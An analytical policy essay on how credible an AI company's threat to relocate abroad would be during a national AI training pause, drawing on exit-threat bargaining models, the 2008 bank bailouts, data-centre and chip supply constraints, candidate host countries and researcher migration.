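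Clark and colleagues find that a government's uncertainty about whether a citizen can leave tends to favour the citizen. People who couldn't leave would get nothing from a government that knew it, but may get concessions from one that doesn't. A government gains nothing from hiding how much it needs someone, because a person who expects to be ignored may leave without asking for concessions. A government that privately wants to keep an AI company could therefore lose it by appearing too firm.

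Bernhagen and Bräuninger, in *Structural Power and Public Policy*, study when officials should believe business warnings they can't check. Their model covers any claim that a policy will do serious economic damage. A business knows whether a policy will hurt it badly or only slightly, and can pay for a campaign to say the harm is severe. The campaign is credible if it costs more than a slightly affected business would lose from the policy, because such a business would not pay for it. If campaigning is cheap, businesses claim severe harm whether or not they face it. Officials then back down if the economic damage they expect outweighs what they would lose by breaking their promises to voters.

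Businesses that exaggerate also risk losing access to officials. But Bernhagen and Bräuninger assume in their main model that officials discover a false claim only if they go ahead with the policy. This assumption seems right for threats to leave. If a government relaxes a pause to keep a company, it never learns whether the company would have left, and the same threat can work again.

Two cases illustrate the model. In Britain, four large banks had almost 90% of the market for small-business banking and made excess profits of $525 million a year. When the government moved to make them pay interest on small firms' accounts or drop charges, the banks warned that this could raise the price of loans and harm the firms the measure was meant to help. But the Competition Commission had examined the banks' accounts and found that returns on this business were at least seven percentage points above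 the cost of equity, the return that shareholders require. The government went ahead, and the banks agreed to the measures in July 2002. A manager at HSBC, one of the four, put its lobbying costs at less than $20,000 over eighteen months.

In 1992, the government of the German state of Hesse decided to stop using the plastic PVC in new social housing. The industry predicted up to 10,000 job losses, took out full-page advertisements and brought 6,000 workers to a demonstration outside the state parliament in June 1993. Unemployment in Hesse had risen by 28% in a year, and the government backed down in July. Yet a study published in 1994 found that substitutes would have raised the cost of social housing by about 2%, less than building costs usually fluctuate.

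Bernhagen and Bräuninger chose these cases to match particular conditions in their model, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Still, the Hesse case shows how an expensive campaign can mislead. The industry spent heavily because it feared that other German states would copy the ban, so its spending reflected its concern about the precedent and was very weak evidence about jobs in Hesse. AI companies could have the same motive, since a pause in one country might encourage other countries to pause.

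A company can give better evidence that it will leave by starting to move. A company that means to leave has to pay for offices and power abroad anyway, while a bluffer would be wasting the money. But a government that waits for this evidence may wait too long to bargain, because a company that has started to move is harder to keep. If it has already spent 20 of its 25 in moving costs and can't get the money back, only 5 remains to be paid, so leaving is now worth 95 instead of 75. A concession that made staying worth 75 would have been enough before the move began, but is now 20 too small.

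### How long the pause lasts

A company gains from moving only during the part of the pause that remains once the move is complete. Let T be the expected length of the pause in months, M the months needed to move, g the extra value the company gets from each month abroad while the pause continues at home, and C the cost of moving. If T is longer than M, the net gain from leaving is g(T − M) − C. If the pause ends before the move does, the company loses C.

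Suppose a move takes 20 months and each month of freedom is worth $1 billion. A five-year pause then leaves 40 useful months abroad, which matches the difference between A and H in the first model.

| Length of pause | Useful months abroad | Gain from leaving after moving costs of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | −25 |
| 2 years | 4 | −21 |
| 3 years 9 months | 25 | 0 |
| 5 years | 40 | 15 |
| 10 years | 100 | 75 |

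A single wait of 60 to 90 days would end before a company could finish moving. But the waiting period in Amodei's outline would apply again to each significantly more capable model. If a company released three such models a year and waited 90 days each time, the waits would add up to about nine months a year.

Repeated waits would still be a weak reason to leave, because they restrict little of a company's work. Suppose that each month of waiting costs the company a tenth as much as a month of a full pause. Over the 100 useful months in the ten-year example, 75 months of waiting would cost as much as 7.5 months of a full pause, well below the 25 months' worth that moving would cost. Companies would worry more about the agency's power to lengthen the wait, since they would have to plan for the waits they expected in future.

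Investors did not seem to see the proposal as a serious threat to profits. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's plan. This evidence covers only one company on one morning, and investors may have been reacting to other parts of the announcement.

Lifland argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it will probably require international coordination. In the model, a longer pause makes moving more attractive, while an agreement that covers likely destinations makes it less attractive. A long pause in one country is therefore the most exposed to exit threats. A government that insists the pause will last ten years also gives companies a reason to start moving at once.

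Moving takes time, so the government's losses are delayed. Clark and colleagues analyse a tax rise where the government collects one more period of revenue before an investor can leave. If the tax rises from 20% to 30%, the government backs down only if it values each period's revenue at least a third as much as the previous period's. A minister facing an election in six months might therefore worry less about a relocation that will take two years than about cancelled data centres or falling share prices, which can hurt much sooner. But an announcement that a famous company is leaving could still cause political damage right away.

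### The bank rescues of 2008

The model implies that a company should be better able to defy a government when most of its income is outside that government's reach. Culpepper and Reinke tested this idea on the financial crisis in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*. They argue that companies can use structural power deliberately in negotiations, and that it also works through officials' fear of lost investment. A bank's outside option was having enough income elsewhere to withstand punishment by its home regulators, whether or not it threatened to leave.

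After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, the American and British governments wanted to put public money into all their large banks in return for shares. If only the weak banks took part, the public would own stakes in the worst banks and miss the gains when the healthy ones recovered. The healthy banks disliked the plan because it would dilute their shareholders, invite political interference and make them look in need of rescue.

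HSBC refused, telling British officials that it didn't need the money and would go to court if they tried to make the bank take it. It also sent the head of its British business, rather than its chief executive or chairman, to meetings with the finance minister. Officials discovered only during these negotiations that they had no threat that would work.

Barclays was weaker than HSBC and more dependent on Britain, and at first it stayed open to taking government money. After HSBC announced its refusal, Barclays looked for private capital and raised it in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Culpepper and Reinke think Barclays would have had to accept government money if HSBC had not refused first. Only Royal Bank of Scotland and the merged Lloyds and HBOS took government money.

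In the United States, Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson called in the heads of nine major banks on 13 October. His talking points warned that regulators would require any reluctant bank to take the money. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and said they would call the next day to tell the bank it was short of capital, and that it wouldn't be able to raise any privately. All nine banks took the money.

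Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and HSBC were healthy. Since January 2007 their market values had fallen by only 7%, 13% and 14%, while other large banks had lost nearly half of theirs. The main difference between the three was where they earned their money. Culpepper and Reinke found the same pattern in France and Germany.

| Bank | Home country | Share of income earned at home | Response to the government's plan |
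|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | United States | 100% | Objected, then joined |
| Crédit Mutuel | France | 94% | Objected, then joined |
| JP Morgan | United States | 75% | Joined, though it did not need the money |
| BNP Paribas | France | 47% | Joined |
| Deutsche Bank | Germany | 27% | Refused |
| HSBC | Britain | 22% | Refused |

The American government made $8–10 billion on its bank investments, while Britain lost an estimated $14 billion. Lobbying can't easily explain the difference, because American banks had more political money and better access to the Treasury than British banks. In a later summary, Culpepper attributes HSBC's strength to how little it depended on Britain rather than how much Britain depended on it.

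Price doesn't explain HSBC's refusal well either. Britain asked for a 12% dividend and the United States for 5%, but the US government also took the right to buy shares later at their crisis price, which made the two deals similarly expensive for healthy banks. Barclays accepted private money on even more expensive terms to avoid having the state as a shareholder.

The law is a more serious rival explanation. British officials told Culpepper and Reinke that they had no power to make a healthy bank sell them shares. Culpepper and Reinke reply that American banks could also have sued, but that only a bank with little to fear from its regulators would do so. That is plausible, but the study can't fully separate the effect of HSBC's foreign income from the effect of British officials' weak legal powers. In the model, these are a high value abroad and a low chance of being blocked, and HSBC had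 both.

Woll's explanation, based on how well the banks cooperated, also fits the contrast between France and Germany. A handful of banks in four countries is too little evidence to show whether cooperation matters more than a company's ability to do without a country's market. A government should get the AI companies to negotiate together if Woll is right, but should look first at which of them could do without its market if Culpepper and Reinke are right.

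Threats to leave over bankers' pay also give some support for judging a threat's credibility by how much a company earns in its home market. Large financial firms routinely made such threats when the European Union, Switzerland and the United States tightened their rules on pay. When Culpepper and Reinke wrote, no exodus had followed, and the threats seemed to have had little effect on lawmakers. Leaving would have meant giving up the profits in those markets.

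### Which bank an AI company resembles

The credibility of an American AI company's threat to leave depends more on how much of its future income American officials could take away than on where it is based. On paper, such a company looks like Wells Fargo. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco and an application to list on Nasdaq. But HSBC's London headquarters gave British officials little leverage.

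An AI company that earned three-quarters of its revenue from American customers would be in much the same position as JP Morgan. HSBC earned more in Hong Kong than in Britain, and British regulators could do little about its large base of deposits in Asia. An AI company that earned three-quarters of its revenue abroad would resemble HSBC only if it could keep serving its foreign customers without American help. If it served them from data centres in the United States, American officials could reach that income too, and sales figures by country would overstate the company's independence.

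The comparison with HSBC is also imperfect because HSBC turned down an offer and carried on as before, without having to move anything. An AI company can't turn down a binding pause. If it trains its models in the United States, it would have to move its training runs to escape the pause, paying the moving costs and risking that the government will stop it. An AI company with the same share of foreign income as HSBC would therefore be in a weaker bargaining position.

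Barclays may be the better guide to what happens after the first company leaves. Its departure would show the others that the government could not, or would not, block a move. They would lower their estimates of q, and threats that had been empty could become credible. A government might therefore spend more on stopping the first departure than that company alone was worth to it.

The people who decide whether a company leaves may also care about more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of its board, and a company controlled by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder decisions. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

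Such motives could make a departure more or less likely than the financial model implies. Leaders who believed that a pause would let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first might move at a loss to keep the work going. Or they might turn down a profitable move because it would put their most capable models under a foreign government's control.

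## What an AI company would have to move

The model in the last section used a single cost and a single duration for a move, but some parts of an AI company are much easier to move abroad than others. The table shows roughly how easily each part could move if the home government did not resist. The times for data centres come from research discussed below, and the others are estimates.

| Part of the company | How portable it is | Time to move | Who else must agree |
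|---|---|---|---|
| Legal headquarters and offices | Fairly | Months | Shareholders, and the host country for visas |
| Model weights | Very | Minutes to hours | Nobody |
| Chips already in use | Barely | Months, if a powered building is ready for them | Their owner, usually a cloud company |
| Data centres and electricity | Not at all, so the company must build or rent others | About two to three and a half years, plus a year to reach full capacity | The host government, grid operators and equipment makers |
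| Cloud contracts | Fairly, if the provider has spare chips abroad | Weeks to years | The provider |
| Finance | Partly | Months | Investors and banks |
| Customers | They stay where they are | No time, if the company can serve them from abroad | The customers and their governments |

### Moving the headquarters or moving the training

Moving the legal headquarters is the easiest way to leave and changes the least. If a company registers in London but trains its models in Texas, a US pause on training still stops it. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a company seeking real independence would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. If it kept using American cloud providers, the US government could enforce its restrictions through them.

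An AI company can keep its headquarters and its chips in different countries. Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips and export controls, explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it remotely. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain firms have their headquarters with where the work happens, and finds many such splits. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor local activity establishes government control by itself.

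An American company that trained its models in Abu Dhabi would be in the opposite position from the one registered in London. A pause would apply to its training there only if the law covered what American companies do abroad, but American officials could still fine the company and summon its executives.

American AI companies already have large offices abroad. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking record amounts of office space in London. These offices would make it easier to move staff, some of whom might leave on their own, but would not supply the chips the companies need.

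### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a yam News report (2026) on the same data.

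Europe has especially little to offer a company that wanted to rent existing capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. The sites under construction do little to change this. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) covers more than 60 of the largest sites operating or under construction in July 2026. Most are American, and China has three.

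Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, so a developer that wanted to ship them abroad would usually need the owner's permission. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These are American companies with much more to lose in the United States than one customer's business. Google develops frontier models on its own chips, so it would need fewer permissions, but it holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute and would have far more to move.

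The company might do better to leave its old chips behind and order new ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and no chips wore out, the world's total computing power would grow 6.25-fold in two years, and chips sold during those two years would provide 84% of it. A company that lost every chip it uses today could therefore recover if it got its share of the new supply.

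It would have to get that share from very few suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that only a handful of firms make the specialised memory and the lithography machines that chipmakers need. Demand already exceeds supply, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports growing strain on component supply. Even if no government interfered, a newcomer abroad would compete with American cloud companies for the same output.

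Huawei is the main alternative outside the American supply chain, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that could fall to around 1% by 2028.

### How long a new data centre takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a data centre takes to start running once it has its permits and a confirmed source of power. Their estimates average across sites that connect to the grid and sites that start with their own gas turbines. The estimates exclude the time spent finding a site and the year or so needed to reach full capacity.

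In the last section's model, the company breaks even only if the pause lasts at least 25 months longer than the move. That model assumed the move takes 20 months, and the table uses the estimated time for each country instead.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Length of pause at which a move breaks even, in months |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 47 |
| Britain | 34 | 59 |
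| South Korea | 40 | 65 |
| Germany | 42 | 67 |

Building in the United States takes 24 months on average. All of these averages are for 100-megawatt sites, which are too small for frontier training, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Colt, another American company, opened a smaller one in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Size alone need not slow a project down, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

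Connecting to the grid causes the most delay. Data centres can wait up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in Britain. Generating power on site with gas turbines can save a year or more, but large turbines now take two to three years to arrive, and one of the biggest manufacturers has sold out through 2028. On-site power works better for hundreds of megawatts than for the gigawatts that the largest planned sites will use.

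A host country can't easily make up for a slow grid with cheap electricity. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million over its life, more than the $441 million cost of doubling its electricity price. Cheap land and labour make little difference either, because about 80% of the upfront cost is computing equipment, which sells for similar prices everywhere.

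### The data centres already going up abroad

A company that had started building abroad before a pause could skip much of this wait, and several American companies have already started. Latitude Media lists OpenAI's five-gigawatt Stargate UAE project, a $10 billion partnership between Google and the Saudi company Humain, $15.2 billion of Microsoft investment in the United Arab Emirates and a 500-megawatt xAI data centre in Saudi Arabia. All were still under construction in spring 2026.

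At five gigawatts, Stargate UAE would have more than thirty times the power of Abilene's first phase, so it would be large enough to train frontier models. Filling it with chips is harder. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, reports that the American government approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for Humain and the Emirati company G42. The Abilene site had about 100,000 by the end of 2025. Stargate UAE's buildings could be ready years before the American government approves enough chips to fill them.

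American policy could also make it harder to move data centres abroad. *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centres in foreign countries.

### Weights, money and customers

According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send that abroad in under 15 minutes. Developers also make many copies of the weights during training, and nobody can reliably prove that a company has deleted them all. A government should therefore assume that a determined company could get its weights out of the country.

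An AI company that moved only its model weights abroad could not carry on as before. Barnett estimates that a model that runs on a few chips may need 10,000 to 100,000 to train. A halt on large training runs would still let the company run its existing models at home, so moving them abroad would gain it little unless those models could do much of the research on their successors.

An AI company could move some of its funding abroad. Venture investment in 2025 came to roughly $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Even the American total is only about half of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend on AI data centres in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. A company that left the United States would lose access to the industry's richest backers. Gulf sovereign wealth funds are the most obvious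 replacement, and they already hold stakes in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute, but Anthropic has full access to American investors. Redwood Research expects that a company that left the United States against the government's wishes would lose its American investors and bank accounts, along with any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the country, which includes nearly all the large ones.

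An AI company's customers don't have to move, but they might not stay with the company if it switches to a new supplier of computing power. Brookings notes that training can happen almost anywhere, while answering users' queries works better near the users. A company could train its models in the Gulf and serve Americans from rented data centres in Virginia, if American law still allowed it.

Losing even a few of those customers could outweigh the advantages of a new location. In the Carnegie model, a data centre is worth 3.5% more in the Emirates than in the United States, and 5% more revenue raises its value by about 8.5%. If lost revenue lowers the value at the same rate, losing about 2% of revenue would cancel the Emirates' advantage.

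### Where a company could go

The Gulf states look best on speed and money. Officials in the Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and several large sites are already under construction. But the Gulf depends on Washington for chips. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the relationship as asymmetric interdependence, in which the Gulf helps the United States expand AI quickly and the United States supplies the advanced technology. War on the Rocks, a site on military affairs, describes American control of cloud services and compute as a way to keep Gulf governments in line with American security preferences.

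The Gulf is also a dangerous place for data centres. Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's centres there on 1 March 2026, and Iran has threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a prolonged war would make a data centre in the Emirates worth 7.8% less than one in the United States. Researchers at AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf Arab states, don't expect the attacks to end the region's AI plans, but they think some of the largest projects could stall.

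Canada and Finland rank close behind the United States in the Carnegie ranking, helped by cheap power and cool weather. Canada's weakness as a destination is its dependence on the United States. After the American government restricted new Anthropic models in June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying too heavily on American providers, according to the Associated Press' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Canada might therefore welcome an AI company, but it would have trouble defying the United States to keep one.

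The European Union has a large market and therefore more bargaining power. In mid-2026, Austrian politicians wrote a letter urging it to offer Anthropic a new home. In *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, a Norwegian report on the letter, Knudsen (2026) questions how realistic that is. The EU had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Its plan for very large public-private AI data centres had attracted 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but construction had not begun a year later. The EU also has its own law on advanced AI models, so a company that moved there would still face regulation.

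Britain has the offices and the researchers, but grid connections are slow outside Scotland. Singapore has rich state investors and predictable courts, but little spare land or power. A company could put its headquarters in Singapore and its chips in neighbouring Malaysia, where grid waits are under three years. That would invite American suspicion, because Epoch AI has found trade data consistent with $3 billion of chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia.

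| Destination | Power | Chips already there | Capital | Law | Independence from Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Fast, but at risk from war | Few so far, large sites under construction | Very large state funds | Permissive for builders | Low |
| Britain | Slow in most places | Few | Good, but far below American levels | Predictable | Low to moderate |
| European Union | Good in Finland, slow in Germany | Under 5% of the world's compute | Moderate | Its own AI rules | Moderate |
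| Canada | Good | Few | Moderate | Predictable | Low |
| Singapore | Scarce | Few | Large state funds | Predictable | Low to moderate |

The entries on capital, law and independence are judgements rather than measurements. The last column matters for two reasons. A country that depends on Washington can do less to help a company if Washington tries to stop the move, and Washington can more easily persuade that country to join the pause.

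China is the one large destination that Washington does not control. But the country has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and already struggles to get chips for its own companies. An American company that moved there would also put its most valuable technology within reach of the Chinese state.

### Whether there is anywhere to go

Some sceptics conclude that exit threats are empty because companies have no suitable place to go. They argue that only the United States, China and perhaps the EU are large enough to support a frontier company, and that every smaller country depends on one of them. An obvious reply is that American companies are already building huge data centres in the Gulf with the American government's help.

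The reply is right that the physical obstacles are shrinking as others solve the problems of land, power and construction. But the Gulf projects have the US government's permission. Redwood Research argues that officials who allow chip exports would still object to losing a company. When Nvidia sells chips abroad, its profits and jobs stay in the United States, and the government can cut off later sales. The government would struggle to bring back a company that had left. So the Gulf sites show that frontier training abroad is feasible, but they are weak evidence that a company could do it against the US government's wishes.

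Allied governments could try to create a better destination. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written by Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, sets out steps for attracting an American company. In an interview with Reed, Leicht put the cost of building frontier models in a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the largest American technology companies are spending on data centres in 2026. Finding the money may be easier than staying united. The coalition would also have to withstand American pressure without any member defecting, according to guywj's summary of Leicht's argument in *The Future's Not Set*.

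Data centres in orbit would do little to help a company escape national rules. Redwood Research points out that the company would still depend on the same suppliers to replace its chips. Under the Outer Space Treaty, countries also keep jurisdiction over the spacecraft they register.

### What binds most tightly

New chips are the hardest thing to replace, because almost all of them come through a few companies that depend on American technology or customers. Finance is the next hardest, because a company could replace American investors with Gulf funds but couldn't easily do without the global banking system. Cloud contracts bind companies like Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google, though they would matter less to all three if the companies could buy chips directly. Replacing the electricity supply would mostly take time.

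Redwood Research thinks a company that left without its American assets would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. A pause weakens that argument somewhat, because the company's American rivals would have to stop training larger models. The company could then overtake them even if it fell well behind its own earlier plans.

Better methods could also reduce the number of chips the company needed. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A company abroad with only 1% of the compute now needed to match today's best models at home would catch up with those models in about four years at the slow end of that range, or just over one year at the fast end. Progress might be slower if the company had few chips for experiments, or if the pause also restricted research at home. But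 a shortage of chips would hold a company back much more during a one-year pause than during a five-year one.

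## Researchers and new projects that move without the company

A country that pauses AI development can lose researchers and new projects even if every AI company stays where it is and nobody threatens the government. A researcher whose project has become illegal can take a job in Paris or Shenzhen. A founder who would have started a company in San Francisco can start it in Abu Dhabi, and an existing company can build its next laboratory in London while keeping its headquarters in California.

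Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but they can't detect the knowledge an engineer takes abroad. The loss is also hard to recognise when it happens. In 2023, researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta to start Mistral, a French AI company. Their former employers carried on as before, and France gained a competitor to them.

### What visa limits did to skilled jobs

The best evidence on this route comes from other restrictions on skilled work. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) studied the H-1B, the most widely used American visa for skilled foreign workers. A multinational that can't get a visa for someone can hire a similar person at one of its foreign offices instead. Glennon combined visa records with government surveys of American multinationals to see how many visas each firm wanted, how many it got and how many people it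 employed abroad.

After a cut in the number of visas in 2004, firms that had relied heavily on them increased their foreign employment by 27% more than other firms, according to *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary by NBER, the research bureau that published the study. Those firms might have been expanding abroad anyway, so the study also compares firms in 2007 and 2008, when demand was so high that the government held lotteries for the visas. Chance helped decide which firms got fewer visas than they wanted, and firms with bigger shortfalls still hired more people abroad and opened more foreign offices. Most of the extra jobs went to India, China and Canada.

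In the latest version of the paper, Glennon estimates that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa rejection, and that the most international firms hired 0.9. At those rates, an average multinational that lost 200 research jobs to a pause would add 80 abroad, and one of the most international firms would add 180. The higher rate may be more accurate for the leading AI companies, because they already have large foreign offices.

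Neither rate applies exactly to a pause. The firms Glennon studied could still do the work in the United States if they found someone else to do it. A pause forbids the work itself, which is a stronger reason to do it elsewhere. But frontier research is harder to move, because a researcher needs thousands of chips, while a software engineer in Vancouver needs little more than an office.

A pause could also force out foreign researchers who want to stay. An H-1B visa ties its holder to the employer that applied for it, so a researcher who lost a job because of the pause would have to find another sponsor or leave.

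### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

The American stem-cell policy of 2001 was closer to a pause than visa limits are, because it restricted a kind of research rather than who may do a job. On 9 August that year, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use new lines if private donors or state governments paid for the work.

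Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 1,033 American stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 and received 365 usable replies. A similar survey of scientists in less controversial biomedical fields received 1,029 replies. Among laboratory heads, 34% of those in stem-cell research said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of those in the other fields. For stem-cell scientists, working in a state with restrictive laws was associated with a further 1.1-point increase in the likelihood of leaving, on a ten-point scale.

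Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as those in other fields to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year, according to extracts from another of Levine's articles in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). But 34% of all the offers stem-cell scientists reported were for jobs in California, where voters had approved about $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004.

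Scientists who had plans or offers to move may not have moved, and about two-thirds of the stem-cell scientists did not give usable answers. Those who were thinking of leaving may also have been more willing to reply. Publication records, which show where scientists actually worked, suggest a much smaller exodus. Moves abroad by human embryonic stem-cell researchers rose in 2003, but the increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the number soon fell back. Among those who changed cities, the estimated probability of going to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006.

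American research still suffered, but Furman, Murray and Stern found that the policy's effect on it shrank in later years, and that work published in elite journals or with foreign collaborators had no long-term decline. Scientists adapted, partly by working with people in countries with looser rules. AI researchers under a pause could do the same without moving, by advising a foreign team over video calls.

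A federal halt on training runs would be harsher than the stem-cell policy because no state could offer researchers a way around it. Those determined to continue would have to go abroad, so the survey's high figures are more relevant to a pause than the small number of stem-cell scientists who left the country.

Levine's respondents also ranked what would attract them to a new place. Among laboratory heads, the most common first choice was a strong network of collaborators, at nearly 37%, while only 15% chose state funding. If AI researchers feel the same way, a host government would struggle to attract the first few with money alone, but each one who came would make it easier to recruit the next.

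### Where AI researchers were moving in 2025 and 2026

The United States has the most leading AI authors and inventors, with 220,520, followed by India with 50,460, according to ETV Bharat (2026). But Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. So for every 100 who moved there in 2017, about 55 did a year before the latest count, and 11 in the latest count. Fortune (2026) reports that more were still arriving than leaving.

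Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* looks at a more select group, researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 46% of them worked in the United States and 27% in China. By 2025 the shares were 34% and 41%. Two changes account for most of China's gain. The share of authors who took their first degree in China rose by 11 percentage points to 57%, and 69% of them now work there, up from 57% in 2022. The United States keeps 89% of its own graduates.

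Carnegie also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025. That figure matches the gap between the share of the sample working in the country and the share who earned their first degree there, so it seems to measure moves over whole careers rather than migration in a single year. It can't show whether researchers have recently started to leave.

Governments and companies are recruiting hard. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Top AI specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Foreign universities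 are offering American scientists in all fields stable funding and academic freedom, according to Fortune's *'I don't think here is our home anymore'* (2026).

The results so far are modest, at least for China. Carnegie counts 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China. Similarly, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules made a country more attractive to these scientists, but that China appealed mostly to the Chinese diaspora.

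Some of those who do move have worked at frontier AI companies. Yonglong Tian, formerly of OpenAI, now leads work on multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) at the Chinese company Tencent, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). In November 2026, 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026) relayed a report that another OpenAI researcher, who had led the development of ChatGPT's voice feature, had returned to China. According to an unconfirmed rumour, he was joining Tian's team. If true, this is an example of one researcher's move making the next easier.

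A government that relied on such data to watch for an exodus would learn of it late. Carnegie did not publish its count of authors at the 2025 conference until September 2026. The count would also miss researchers who joined a secretive laboratory and stopped publishing, and students who decided never to come to the United States.

### What departing staff could rebuild

People who leave take their knowledge of which methods work and which experiments failed. They can't legally take the company's model weights, but a new team could start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Carnegie notes that Chinese developers keep releasing such models soon after each American advance.

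Well-known researchers can also raise money before they have anything to sell. Wan Tiannan (2026), writing for the Chinese site ifeng, reports that Lin Junyang, who had led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, raised several hundred million dollars for a company with no product or announced name. That sum is well under 1% of the $125 billion a year that Leicht thinks a group of allied democracies would need to build frontier models. When Jeff Dean left Google with three senior researchers in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, Google planned to buy a stake and supply cloud services. A team that left to escape an American pause could not count on that kind of help.

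Chips are therefore the main limit on a new laboratory, and a team with none can't do much with its knowledge. Suppose a foreign developer has 5% as many chips as a leading American company, and newcomers teach it methods that get four times as much out of each chip. It can then work as if it had 20%. The same newcomers would add far less to a start-up still waiting for its first chips. Departing researchers would strengthen existing foreign developers sooner than they would create new ones, and there are few existing developers. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen companies in China can keep up heavy spending on pretraining.

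It is uncertain how much a few researchers matter to an AI company. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has called keeping the team together the company's biggest risk. According to Wan, rivals hired several of its main researchers, and the technical report on its V4 model lists ten of almost 300 authors as departed. DeepSeek still finished the model. This suggests that a strong company can survive losing some leading people, but it is little evidence of how much they helped the companies they joined.

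China may also need American staff less than it once did. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China now produces frontier researchers who never trained or worked abroad. Smaller countries with money and chips but few experienced researchers would probably gain more than China from each researcher who moved there.

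### Countries that refuse monitoring

Departing researchers could weaken a pause without training a frontier model. Barnett argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model. Governments could enforce the restrictions by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Researchers who moved to a country that refused to cooperate would escape this monitoring.

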